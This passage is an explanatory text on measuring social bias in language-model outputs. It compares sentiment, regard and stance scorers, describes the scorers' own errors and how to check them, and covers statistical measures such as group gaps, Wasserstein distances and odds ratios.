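In respect contexts, sentiment and regard are nearly the same. Someone who "was known for" something is usually known for a trait, and the adjectives that describe the trait also set the tone of the sentence. A better sentiment scorer would fix most of VADER's errors there.

Job descriptions are different because they use plain language for work that people value very differently. "XYZ worked as a judge" and "XYZ worked as a pimp" both state a fact plainly, but they convey different regard because of what readers know about judges and pimps. In these texts, even the annotators' own sentiment labels had a correlation of only 0.70 with regard, so a perfect sentiment scorer would still be a mediocre measure of regard. VADER's mistakes lowered the correlation to 0.54.

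Sheng and colleagues chose the samples from texts that VADER had rated positive or negative, which excludes sentences like the one about the pimp, where VADER detects no sentiment. The correlations in the table therefore don't measure how well VADER tracks regard across everything GPT-2 writes about jobs.

#### The regard classifier

Sheng and colleagues next trained a classifier to predict regard. They used 212 samples for training, 60 for choosing between versions and 30 for the final test. The best classifier started from BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained to fill in missing words. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

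| Method | Accuracy on the 60 samples | Accuracy on the 30 test samples |
|---|---|---|
| TextBlob, a sentiment scorer | 53% | 50% |
| VADER | 63% | 57% |
| Small neural network trained from scratch | 58% | 44% |
| The same network with pretrained word representations | 61% | 58% |
| BERT | 81% | 79% |

BERT was about equally accurate in both contexts, at 78% for respect and 79% for occupation. VADER's labels were about as accurate as those of the small networks trained on regard, which suggests that a model starting with almost no knowledge of language can learn little from 212 examples. BERT already had that knowledge, so it only had to learn the task.

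A test of 30 texts is very small. Each text changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points, only nine of the texts were negative, and the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 79% runs from about 62% to 90%. Averaging over five runs doesn't narrow that interval, because each run used the same 30 texts. The result on the other 60 samples also favors BERT, so it very probably predicts regard better than VADER, but its error rate is much less certain.

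#### What it found in GPT-2

Sheng and colleagues used the classifier to score 500 GPT-2 texts for each group in each context. Black people received more negative regard than White people, and gay people more than straight people, in both contexts. Which sex received more negative regard depended on the type of prompt, as described earlier.

VADER showed broadly the same pattern in respect contexts, but the regard classifier found larger gaps in the share of negative texts. In occupation contexts, the regard classifier labelled more texts as neutral than VADER did, and it found wider gaps in negative texts and narrower gaps in positive ones. The two scorers differed similarly on texts from an older Google language model, although that model was less biased overall. Sheng and colleagues conclude that studies relying on sentiment may underestimate bias.

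That conclusion is reasonable for these prompts. The classifier mislabels perhaps one text in five, so some of the extra gap could be error, but the human labels showed a similar widening. Those labels can't be used to measure the size of the gaps, because the labelled samples include equal numbers of texts that VADER rated positive and negative for every group and so aren't representative of what GPT-2 writes.

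### Stereotypes that show no disrespect

Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, object that three levels of regard are too few. A sentence that ranks XYZ above every other man in power and one about XYZ's fondness for books both count as positive, though the first is surely the stronger compliment. More seriously, "XYZ worked as a nurse" and "XYZ worked as a doctor" both count as positive too, so a model could make every woman a nurse and every man a doctor and still have equal regard scores for women and men.

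Their alternative is to score each occupation by how strongly it is associated with women or men. They represent words as vectors, lists of numbers derived from how people use each word, and find the direction *g* that separates pairs such as "she" and "he". The score of an occupation with vector *w* is

$$b = w \cdot g$$

so that words used more like "she" score higher. Yeo and Chen sampled 100 texts about women and 100 about men from GPT-2. The occupations averaged 0.096 for women and 0.009 for men. XLNet, a language model from Google, gave 0.099 and −0.005. The models mostly gave men jobs without a strong association with either sex, and gave women jobs such as housekeeper.

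This score picks up the nurse and doctor examples, but its word vectors come from human text and carry stereotypes, so it partly reflects the bias it is supposed to measure. When Yeo and Chen used vectors with these stereotypes reduced, the averages for GPT-2 moved to 0.040 for women and 0.018 for men, and the difference shrank from 0.087 to 0.022. The score also covers only gender and occupations, while regard applies to any sentence about a person.

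Part of the objection depends on what one wants to measure. Dev and colleagues, who include Sheng, distinguish stereotyping from disparagement. A stereotype is a widely known generalization about a group and can be flattering, such as "Canadians are nice." Disparagement treats a group as less worthy of respect, and a general insult can be aimed at any group. Regard is well suited to detecting disparagement, but it detects a stereotype only when the stereotype also raises or lowers readers' opinion of the group, as in the pimp example. Dev and colleagues list regard as a measure of both harms, which seems generous given the nurse and doctor examples.

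They also point out that in open-ended generation the choice of metric largely determines which harms a study can detect, and they cite BOLD, which combined sentiment, regard, toxicity and other measures. For occupations, the simplest addition is to count the job titles a model gives to each group. Suppose 20% of the women a model describes are nurses, compared with 1% of the men. Those sentences may not add to the regard gap, but a table of job titles would show the difference.

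The complaint about strength is harder to answer. Averaging over many texts can show that a model praises one group more often than another, but not that it praises that group more warmly. A scale with more levels would help if annotators could agree on it. The classifier's probabilities can't be used to measure strength, because they describe how certain a label is.

### Stance

Sentiment and regard are poor guides to what a text argues. "It is a disgrace that people in pain can't buy cannabis legally" sounds angry but supports legalization. A word list is unlikely to identify the stance of such a sentence, because the same angry words could appear in an argument for either side. Researchers now often give a language model the text and the topic, and ask whether the text supports, opposes or is neutral on it.

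Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Value Drifts* to track how a model's stances change during post-training. They selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each answer along with its question and topic. Naming the topic matters because "yes" doesn't always mean support. For example, a model that answers yes to their question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is opposing immigration.

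Instead of recording only the label that GPT-4o chose, they used the probability it gave to each. A language model's software can report these as log probabilities, written ℓ. Converting them back and scaling them to add up to 1 gives, for each stance *s* and answer *y*,

$$p_s(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_s}}{e^{\ell_{\text{support}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{neutral}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{oppose}}}}$$

If the log probabilities are −0.4 for support, −1.3 for neutral and −3.2 for oppose, the normalised probabilities are 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04. An answer that leans towards support but hedges a good deal therefore counts as partly neutral, whereas a single label would count it as full support.

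The probabilities are then averaged in two steps, first over the five answers to a question and then over the 50 questions on the topic. For topic *T*, with *y*ₓᵢ as the *i*-th answer to question *x*, this comes to

$$v_s(T) = \frac{1}{50 \times 5}\sum_{x=1}^{50}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_s(y_{xi})$$

This gives three numbers per topic. Subtracting opposition from support would reduce them to one, but a model that always stays neutral would then score 0, the same as a model that argues for each side half the time.

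To check the labels, two of the researchers went through 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers. Despite its size, the second check is weaker evidence of accuracy, because two language models can make the same mistakes.

A scorer that works differently provides a more independent check. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort free-text answers into five options, such as that men "almost always" do something. The researchers then rescored the answers with two other language models and a pattern matcher. The matcher searches for the set phrases next to a word for men or women, and gives a score only when exactly one option fits. It will skip many answers, but its scores don't depend on a language model's biases.

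### Which measure suits which question

Suppose a model writes, "After the factory laid him off, the poor man lost his home, and the city should have helped him." The sentiment is negative. Under the annotation rules of Sheng and colleagues, the sentence does not affect regard for the man, because it describes things that happened to him. The stance is support for the position that cities should help people who lose their homes. An analyst who treated the sentiment score as the model's attitude towards poor people would wrongly report a sympathetic answer as contemptuous.

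For people and groups, regard is usually closest to what analysts want to measure, especially when the prompts invite facts such as jobs or crimes. Stance suits policies and claims, provided the analyst can state the position in a sentence. Sentiment suits questions about tone, such as whether a forum's posts about the economy are gloomier than they were a year ago. It also works for concepts without a reputation, such as winter. If the prompts mainly draw out descriptions of character, sentiment can be a close substitute for regard, given the correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of human labels.

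Scoring the same texts for both sentiment and regard takes little extra work and can explain why texts about one group score lower than texts about another. If texts about refugees have low sentiment but neutral regard, the model is probably writing about hardship. Low scores on both would suggest that it portrays refugees themselves badly. Reading a few dozen of the texts will usually show which explanation is right.

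### Regard in studies from 2026

Researchers still use the 2019 prompts and classifier. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to make models less biased, including having a model revise its own answer with steps borrowed from psychology. Regard is one of the paper's two tests of open-ended text. However, its main ranking of methods averages five other benchmarks, in which models choose between sentences, answer multiple-choice questions or work out whom a pronoun refers to. A method's rank is therefore weak evidence of how respectfully the model writes.

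*Dialect vs Demographics* takes the classifier's probability of negative regard for a model's text and subtracts the same probability for a human-written Wikipedia reference text. If the model's text scores 0.30 and the Wikipedia text 0.25, the difference is 0.05. Some of the reference texts are themselves negative because they cover grim history, and without the subtraction, negativity that comes from the subject matter would be attributed to the model.

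*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) is the clearest illustration of how much the scorer matters. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence a model by capping each example's effect and adding random noise. The paper tests whether a model that memorizes less also picks up fewer stereotypes. It compares VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter Google base model pretrained this way, with two ordinary Google base models, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

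The private model looked less biased when the comparison used the probabilities that the models gave to pairs of ready-made sentences. On one standard set, it gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 58% of pairs, compared with 63% for Gemma 3 and 64% for Gemma 2. A model with no preference would score 50%.

For generated text, they used prompts from BOLD and from HolisticBias, a set of templates with over 600 descriptions of people. They labelled each text positive, neutral or negative, once by regard and once by VADER with cut-offs of ±0.5. For each label they subtracted one group's percentage from the other's, and then averaged the sizes of the three differences, ignoring their signs:

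$$\overline{|\Delta|} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{pos}}| + |\Delta_{\text{neu}}| + |\Delta_{\text{neg}}|}{3}$$

| Average gap, in percentage points | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, men and women, regard | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| BOLD, men and women, sentiment | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| BOLD, White and Black people, regard | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| BOLD, White and Black people, sentiment | 3.09 | 2.80 | 3.81 |
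| HolisticBias, men and women, regard | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| HolisticBias, men and women, sentiment | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| HolisticBias, White and Black people, regard | 3.37 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
| HolisticBias, White and Black people, sentiment | 1.73 | 1.68 | 2.12 |

The private model has the smallest gap in three of the four comparisons when scored by regard, but in none when scored by sentiment. Someone who had used only one scorer could have confidently reported that private training makes generated text fairer, or that it doesn't, depending on which scorer they chose.

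The average gap also doesn't show which group the model portrays better, and the two scorers can give opposite results. In VaultGemma's BOLD texts, regard was positive 1.5 points more often for White people than for Black people, and negative 1.1 points less often. VADER labeled the same texts positive 4.6 points less often for White people than for Black people, and negative 2.2 points more often.

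Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 1,000 texts per group and a label that fits 30% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so many of the model rankings in the table could change with a new sample. The models also differ in ways other than privacy, since one comparison model belongs to a newer family and the other is twice as large. Tenorio and colleagues also scored toxicity, but on BOLD no model produced toxic text about any group more than 0.5% of the time, too rarely to tell the models apart.

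They compared only gender and race because, they say, the regard classifier was trained only on those. The 2019 dataset also covered gay and straight people, but it still included only six groups, and its texts were single sentences that GPT-2 wrote from ten openings. Masking the group's name as "XYZ" keeps it out of the training data but doesn't add examples of what models write about other groups, such as remarks about terrorism in texts about Muslims or about begging in texts about the poor. Before using the classifier on religion, nationality or wealth, or on 50-word forum comments, an analyst should have people label a sample of those texts and check how often the classifier agrees with them.

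## Finding the scorer's own errors and biases

Suppose a model writes the same texts about rich and poor people, apart from the words "rich" and "poor". VADER still gives the texts about poor people lower scores, because it rates the word "poor" lower than "rich". An analyst who trusted those scores would report a bias that exists only in the scorer. Drawing more samples doesn't help, since the scores of the new texts contain the same error.

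### Group words that carry a score

Any group word that a scorer counts as good or bad can cause this problem when the answers repeat it. Wald and Pfahler also used a classifier called Detoxify to measure toxicity, which is how abusive or disrespectful a text is. Detoxify rates the word "gay" as severely toxic. In all seven of their models, texts about homosexual people had the highest average toxicity of the 15 groups, and Wald and Pfahler think the word itself could explain this.

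The effect can be large. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* applied several scorers to CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of human-written sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. In the pairs about wealth, VADER scored the more stereotypical sentence 0.43 lower on average, which the survey attributes to the word "poor". The difference was 0.26 for disability and 0.16 for age. GPT-Neo's gap of 0.420 between rich and poor people is about as large as the difference for wealth, so the words alone could account for much of it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because GPT-Neo's replies were longer and may not have repeated the word.

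Trained classifiers learn such errors from their examples. A classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse if it appears more often in abusive training texts than in ordinary ones, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation.

### Dialect, topic, irony and quotation

Other errors depend on how a text is written. The same review describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, whose classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the error came from the people who had labelled the training data. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect. Another team found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so switching training data may not help.

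*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that scorers can also make more mistakes with some writers than with others. An analyst comparing a mostly male forum with a mostly female one could mistake that error for a difference in attitudes.

A text that disparages nobody can score lower because its topic is negative, as with the gloomy texts from Wald and Pfahler's pandemic models. Toxicity scorers make similar mistakes. Among the extreme cases in the fairness survey, Google's Perspective classifier gave a factual sentence about arrest rates for Black people 0.51 out of 1 for "identity attack". It gave the boast "I would kill Michael Jordan one-on-one" 0.69 for "threat".

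Even recent language models have trouble classifying irony. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, had five models classify about 300 Chinese statements, each in a formal version and in an ironic version that appears to endorse the view it mocks. The error rate was 10.9% for the formal versions and 23.5% for the ironic ones, and most of the errors were towards milder labels. People also agreed with each other less on the ironic statements, with a kappa of 0.299 compared with 0.911 on the formal ones.

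When Zhou told four of the models to judge the writer's real intent, their error rate on ironic statements fell from 28.8% to 19.2%. Rewriting the text in formal language first made the errors more common, so cleaning up forum slang before scoring may make the scores less accurate overall.

A text can also report an opinion that it rejects. "He called refugees criminals, and the whole room booed" contains an insult to refugees, but the text as a whole is sympathetic to them. Texts about several people are also hard to score. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which someone "was a pimp and her friend was happy". The first half conveys negative regard for one person and the second conveys positive sentiment about another, so a single score for the whole sentence describes neither of them. Scoring only the sentences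 that mention the target helps a little. A language model can do better if the analyst names the target and asks how the text portrays it.

### When scorers disagree about the same groups

The fairness survey uses the term "differential metric bias" for a scorer's tendency to give groups different scores even when the texts about them are comparable. For a scorer *f* and sets of texts about groups *A* and *B*, it computes

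$$\Delta_f(A,B) = \overline{f(y)}_{y \in A} - \overline{f(y)}_{y \in B}$$

The difference in scores between two sets of texts isolates the scorer's bias only if the texts are identical apart from the group. Otherwise, it also includes real differences between the texts. The survey cites lower regard for Muslims than for Christians on BOLD prompts as possible scorer bias, but the prompts for the two groups come from different Wikipedia sentences, so the texts themselves may differ.

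The Equity Evaluation Corpus is a fairer test because its 8,640 sentences come from templates in which only a name or another word indicating race or gender changes. A sentiment classifier scored sentences about women roughly 0.04 higher than those about men, and sentences with European American names roughly 0.03 higher than those with African American names. Regard scores differed by about 0.02 in both comparisons, and Perspective's toxicity scores showed no reliable difference. These errors are small, but some reported gaps are no larger, such as the 0.031 gap between Christians and Muslims in Wald and Pfahler's model of a Muslim forum.

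The scorers' results differed more on other texts. In a set of Reddit comments, those about sexual minorities scored up to 0.125 higher on toxicity and 0.054 lower on sentiment than those about the majority, but the largest difference in regard was below 0.02. For BOLD's American actors and actresses, average regard was higher for actors (0.914 against 0.897), but VADER's sentiment score was higher for actresses (0.157 against 0.129).

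The survey suggests that regard is the more stable measure because it reacts less to group words, but says it may miss harmful nuances. The survey's results give some support to this concern. On StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes and sentences that contradict them, regard scores were almost the same for both kinds of sentence. A scorer that gave every text the same score would show no gaps either. The survey also applied a regard classifier to texts about religion, which the original classifier's training data didn't cover.

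Scorers can disagree just as sharply about a single text, and each can miss a harmful reply that the other catches. Wald and Pfahler's WallStreetBets model answered a question about women with a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. The reply's toxicity score was 0.826 out of 1, but VADER gave it a clearly positive 0.649. When GPT-Neo wrote that asexual people may have a physical or mental flaw, VADER scored the reply −0.856, but its toxicity score was only 0.250.

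### Language models as scorers

Language models can take context into account, but they have biases of their own. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanizes its target. They compared the answers with human ratings of the same comments, using a statistical model of how a rater chooses between neighbouring answers *k* − 1 and *k*:

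$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

Here θ is how hateful comment *n* is according to the human ratings, while δ and τ account for the question and the answer option. α is rater *j*'s general threshold for calling something hateful, and β is the extra threshold that rater applies to comments about group *m*. If a language model differed from people in the same way for every group, all its β values would be zero.

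Of the 126 values of β (nine models by 14 groups), 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models had a lower threshold than expected for calling comments about Muslims hateful, while most had a higher one for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds. Replacing one scorer with another could therefore reverse a false gap between groups.

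All nine models also called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. This tendency alone wouldn't favor one group over another, because α is the same for every group. The β values are a problem for group comparisons, but they measure how a model's ratings differ from those of human raters, who can be biased too.

Some language models also score text as negative because its subject is grim, even when its attitude is not. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, used Google's Gemma 4 31B to rate the sentiment of literary sentences from 1 to 10. They noticed that it rated sentences about violence, death and crime too negatively, even when the context was positive, but they gave no figure for the size of this error. The same error could lower the scores of admiring texts about groups such as refugees or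 soldiers, because those texts often mention war.

Their results also show that a low average error doesn't make a good scorer. On 1,923 sentences from *The Old Man and the Sea*, Gemma's ratings had an average error of 0.822 points. Answering 5 every time would have had an average error of only 0.597, because people had rated 84% of the sentences close to neutral. On the 305 sentences that weren't close to neutral, Gemma's average error was 1.116, compared with 1.962 for always answering 5.

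Asking a language model to rate texts from a particular group's perspective does not reliably correct its biases. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that such instructions moved the ratings closer to some groups' judgments and further from others', so they made little difference on average. The groups whose judgments the ratings moved away from often included minorities.

### Checking a scorer before trusting it

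**Swap the group word.** *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same when a change to the text leaves its content intact. Replacing one group word with another applies this idea to group comparisons. The analyst takes the texts a model wrote about rich people, changes "rich" to "poor", and scores them again, then does the reverse with the texts about poor people. Here is an example with invented numbers:

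| Mean score | With the word "rich" | With the word "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written about rich people | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Texts written about poor people | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The measured gap is 0.42 − 0.02 = 0.40. Changing the word while keeping the text the same lowers the score by 0.22 in the top row and 0.18 in the bottom row, or 0.20 on average. Half of the measured gap therefore comes from the group word. The other half comes from the rest of the text, since the texts about rich people score 0.20 higher on average when both sets contain the same word. In general, writing *m*(*A*, *b*) for the mean score of texts about group *A* after the swap to *B*'s word, the part that comes from the word is

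$$W = \frac{[m(A,a) - m(A,b)] + [m(B,a) - m(B,b)]}{2}$$

The remaining 0.20 isn't necessarily the model's bias, because the texts may still differ in topic or style in ways that mislead the scorer.

Swapping can also produce nonsense, such as a sentence about rich people who can't afford food. The oddness won't affect a word list's score, but it may affect a language model's. Masking avoids this by replacing every group word with the same neutral label, such as "XYZ". If the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20 after masking, the group words again account for half of the original gap. The mask has to cover synonyms too, and words like "mosque" or "church" can still reveal the group.

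The order of two texts can also affect how a judge compares them. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, had 13 models write persuasive messages to men and to women, then had GPT-4o compare the two versions in both orders on qualities such as warmth and directness. They reversed the sign of the second score and averaged the two. If a judge always adds 1 point for the first text, a true difference of 1 becomes 2 in one order and 0 in the other, which average to 1.

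Before generating any text, the analyst can score a few dozen neutral sentences to find which group words change the score by themselves. For example, "The poor man took the bus on Tuesday" should get about the same score with "rich" in place of "poor". Very short sentences tend to exaggerate the effect because they contain little else to score.

Dialects are harder to test this way. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examines a widely used set of tweets that crowdworkers translated from African American English into standard English. The instructions also let the workers change vocabulary and formality, so a difference in scores between the two versions might not come from the dialect.

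**Compare with human labels, separately for each group.** The useful quantity is the average signed error for group *g*,

$$e(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(y_i) - h(y_i)\right]$$

where *s* is the scorer's score and *h* is the human one. The measured gap between two groups equals the gap in human scores plus *e*(*A*) − *e*(*B*).

Accuracy alone may not reveal this problem. Suppose a scorer labels texts as −1, 0 or +1 and is right 80% of the time for both groups. If all its mistakes are neutral texts about *A* marked positive and neutral texts about *B* marked negative, it adds 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4 to the measured gap in average score between the groups.

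Human labels can also be wrong. Dev and colleagues warn that human ratings of regard can reflect the raters' own biases. *Harm Is Behavioural* describes research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. It is worth including annotators from the groups in question and checking whether the gap changes with the annotators. The choice of annotators can matter a great deal for irony. On a sample of Zhou's ironic statements, the models' error rate was 28.3% judged by the research team's labels and 52.4% judged by a majority of outside annotators.

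**An analyst can check a result by repeating the analysis with a second scorer.** If the two scorers agree on which group scores higher but disagree on how much higher, the analyst can report the direction of the difference with more confidence than its size. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) similarly warns about sentiment scores and suggests treating those from Llama 3.3 70B as "Llama-extracted sentiment".

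Disagreement between two scorers helps reveal the first one's errors only if the second is reasonably accurate. Zhou's second judge had a correlation of 0.450 with the first, but it had also found fewer than 3% of the offensive texts in each of two standard test sets, so the low correlation was weak evidence about the first judge's accuracy. The second scorer needs checking against human labels too.

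### Which errors a baseline removes

Some scorer errors disappear when an analyst subtracts a baseline model's scores. If a scorer takes 0.2 off every text about poor people, it does so for both models, and the error cancels. Others survive, depending on whether the analyst looks at the shift for one target or at the difference of gaps between two:

| Scorer error | Shift for one target | Difference of gaps |
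|---|---|---|
| The same penalty for a group word in both models' texts | Cancels | Cancels |
| A penalty for slang or a grim topic that fine-tuning adds equally to texts about both groups | Remains | Cancels |
| A penalty for slang or a grim topic that fine-tuning adds mainly to texts about one group | Remains | Remains |
| A penalty for a group word that the fine-tuned model repeats less often | Remains | Usually remains |

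Repetition matters because the penalty applies only when the word appears. In another invented example, suppose a scorer deducts 0.30 from any text that contains "poor". If the baseline model repeats the word in 80% of its texts and the fine-tuned model in 30%, the average penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The fine-tuned model then seems 0.15 more positive about poor people, even if its portrayal of them hasn't changed.

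VADER's penalty for the word "poor" can change even if both models repeat it equally often. A word scored −2 lowers a neutral text from 0 to −0.46, but if the other words already add up to −4, it only lowers the text's score from −0.72 to −0.84. Fine-tuning on gloomy posts can therefore shrink the effect of "poor" from 0.46 to 0.12. The gap between rich and poor people was 0.420 in GPT-Neo and between 0.086 and 0.265 in Wald and Pfahler's fine-tuned models. Some of that narrowing could come from changes in tone or repetition.

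Errors that depend on writing style are the most likely to remain when the base and fine-tuned models are compared, because fine-tuning on a forum changes the model's style. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) points out that Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier was trained only on template sentences, which makes it hard to apply to more varied text. It may score a base model's plain sentences correctly but misread the same model's replies after fine-tuning on forum slang. If it misreads replies about one group more than replies about another, the difference of gaps will include that error.

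An analyst can test for this by running the swap test on both models' texts. If *W* is about the same in each, the effect of the group words cancels when the models are compared. The swap test doesn't work for dialect and irony, because there is no single word to swap. For those, people have to label a sample of texts from both models so that the analyst can check whether each group's average error changed with fine-tuning.

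## Turning scores into a measured bias with its uncertainty

Even with a reliable scorer, an analyst still has to reduce thousands of scores to a measure of bias. The simplest measure is the group gap, which is one model's mean score for one target minus its mean score for another:

$$G_M(A,B) = \bar{s}_M(A) - \bar{s}_M(B)$$

GPT-Neo's difference of 0.420 between rich and poor people is a group gap. Swapping the groups reverses its sign. The group gap can miss important differences between two sets of texts, and it would change with new samples or new prompts.

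### What a difference in means can hide

In one experiment, Raj and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own sentences to remove bias, then labelled the results with a regard classifier. If positive texts count as +1, negative texts as −1 and all others as 0, the mean for openings about how others see someone is 0.566 for gay people and 0.574 for women. But 16.2% of the texts about gay people were negative, compared with 10.2% of those about women. The means are almost equal because the texts about gay people were also more often positive. An analyst concerned about disparagement should therefore report the share of negative texts as well as the mean.

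Two shares can be compared by subtraction or by an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The odds ratio for groups *A* and *B* is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means the shares are equal. Statisticians like odds ratios because they fit easily into regressions, but they are harder to interpret than differences. For example, an odds ratio of about 2 could describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%.

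Shares also depend on where the analyst puts the cut-off between negative and neutral. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, avoided that choice by comparing whole distributions of scores. For scores *S* between 0 and 1, they take a cut-off τ, find the share of each group's texts that score above it, and subtract one share from the other. They then average the size of this difference over all cut-offs:

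$$W_1(A,B) = \int_0^1 \left| P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau) \right| d\tau$$

This is called the Wasserstein-1 distance. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we..." and of the same opening with "an accountant", 1,000 of each. The texts about bakers tended to be more positive, and the distance was 0.13, which means that the shares of texts scoring above a cut-off differed by 13 percentage points on average across all cut-offs.

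If one group has the larger share at every cut-off, the distance equals the gap in means. Otherwise, the distance is larger than the gap. Suppose half of a model's texts about one group score 0.1 and half score 0.9, while all its texts about another group score 0.5. The means are equal, but the distance is 0.4.

Huang and colleagues turned this distance into two measures. Their individual fairness measure compares texts from the same template with different groups filled in, then averages the distances over all pairs of groups and all *M* templates:

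$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname*{mean}_{a \neq b}\; W_1\!\left(P_a^m, P_b^m\right)$$

Their group fairness measure first pools each group's texts from all templates, then compares each of the *K* groups with the texts about all groups together:

$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} W_1\!\left(P_a, P_{\text{all}}\right)$$

A higher value means less fairness on both measures, despite their names. The two measures can also give different results. Suppose every text about women scores 0.8 with one template and 0.2 with another, and the scores for men are the other way round. The individual measure is 0.6, but the group measure is 0 because the pooled scores for women and men are identical. GPT-2's bias between the sexes similarly reversed between openings about reputation and openings about jobs. The values of the two measures also can't be compared directly. With two groups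 of equal size, the group measure is half the distance between them, because each group makes up half of the pool it is compared with.

Distances don't show which group scores higher, and they are almost never zero, even for an unbiased model. If both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 50 independent texts per group will still give a distance of about 0.06 on average, and 1,000 will give about 0.014. An analyst can estimate this background level by randomly shuffling the group labels among the texts many times and recalculating the distance each time.

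### What to count as zero

A group gap is zero whenever two groups' scores are equal, even if the model insults both. When the gap isn't zero, it doesn't show whether the model flatters one group or disparages the other. Comparing each group with the average of all groups, as in Huang and colleagues' group measure, makes an unusual group easier to spot, but the result depends on which groups are included.

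Human-written text on the same subject can also serve as the zero point. *Dialect vs Demographics* subtracts the negative regard of a Wikipedia reference from that of the model's text, so a score below zero means that the model's text is less negative than Wikipedia's. This makes it possible to compare subjects as different as politics and gender. It doesn't change the difference between two answers that share a prompt and a reference, because the same number is subtracted from both. The study found that answers to users who described themselves as Singaporean were 0.008 less negative than answers to users who described themselves as White. Since both groups asked for continuations of the same sentences, a less negative reference would hardly have changed this difference.

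Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, either. A cheerful assistant may score below zero for every group because encyclopedias have a drier style. If Wikipedia portrays one group unfairly, a model that portrays it the same way will score zero.

The zero point can also be the answers of a surveyed population, such as the roughly 500 people per task whom Weeber and colleagues compared with language models. This works best when people and models answer the same questions on the same scale, because a survey answer of 4 out of 5 can't be subtracted from a VADER score. Surveys are useful for testing whether a model fine-tuned on a community's posts reproduces the community's attitudes. They are less suitable as a standard of fairness, because a model that perfectly matched a prejudiced population would have a measured bias of zero.

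### "We are" and "They are" in 56 models

In one of the largest studies of this kind, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models favor "us" over "them", as people often do. They tested 77 models, and prompted 56 of them, mostly base models, with simply "We are" and "They are", which name no particular group. They collected 1,000 sentences per prompt from each of the 56, or 112,000 in total, and a classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

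For each model, they ran a logistic regression to predict whether a sentence was positive:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{Ingroup} + \beta_2\,\text{TTR} + \beta_3\,\text{Length}$$

"Ingroup" is 1 for "We are" sentences and 0 for "They are" sentences. TTR, the type-to-token ratio, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it is low for repetitive text. The last two terms adjust for differences in writing quality, so $e^{\beta_1}$ is the odds ratio between "We are" and "They are" sentences of equal length and variety. A corresponding regression predicted negative sentences, with "They are" as the group of interest.

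Of the 56 models, 52 wrote significantly more positively after "We are", and 50 wrote significantly more negatively after "They are". A regression on all the models together gave odds ratios of 1.93 for positive "We are" sentences and 2.15 for negative "They are" sentences. Hu and colleagues describe these results as 93% and 115% "more likely", but they are increases in the odds. The averages in the supplement to Hu and colleagues' preprint allow a direct comparison:

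| Label | After "We are" | After "They are" | Ratio of the shares | Odds ratio from the shares | Odds ratio from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 47.6% | 31.8% | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| Negative | 11.8% | 22.0% | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.15 |

A "We are" sentence was therefore about 50% more likely to be positive, and a "They are" sentence about 86% more likely to be negative. The odds ratio exaggerates the difference more for positive sentences because they are more common. For events that happen only a few percent of the time, an odds ratio and a ratio of shares are almost the same.

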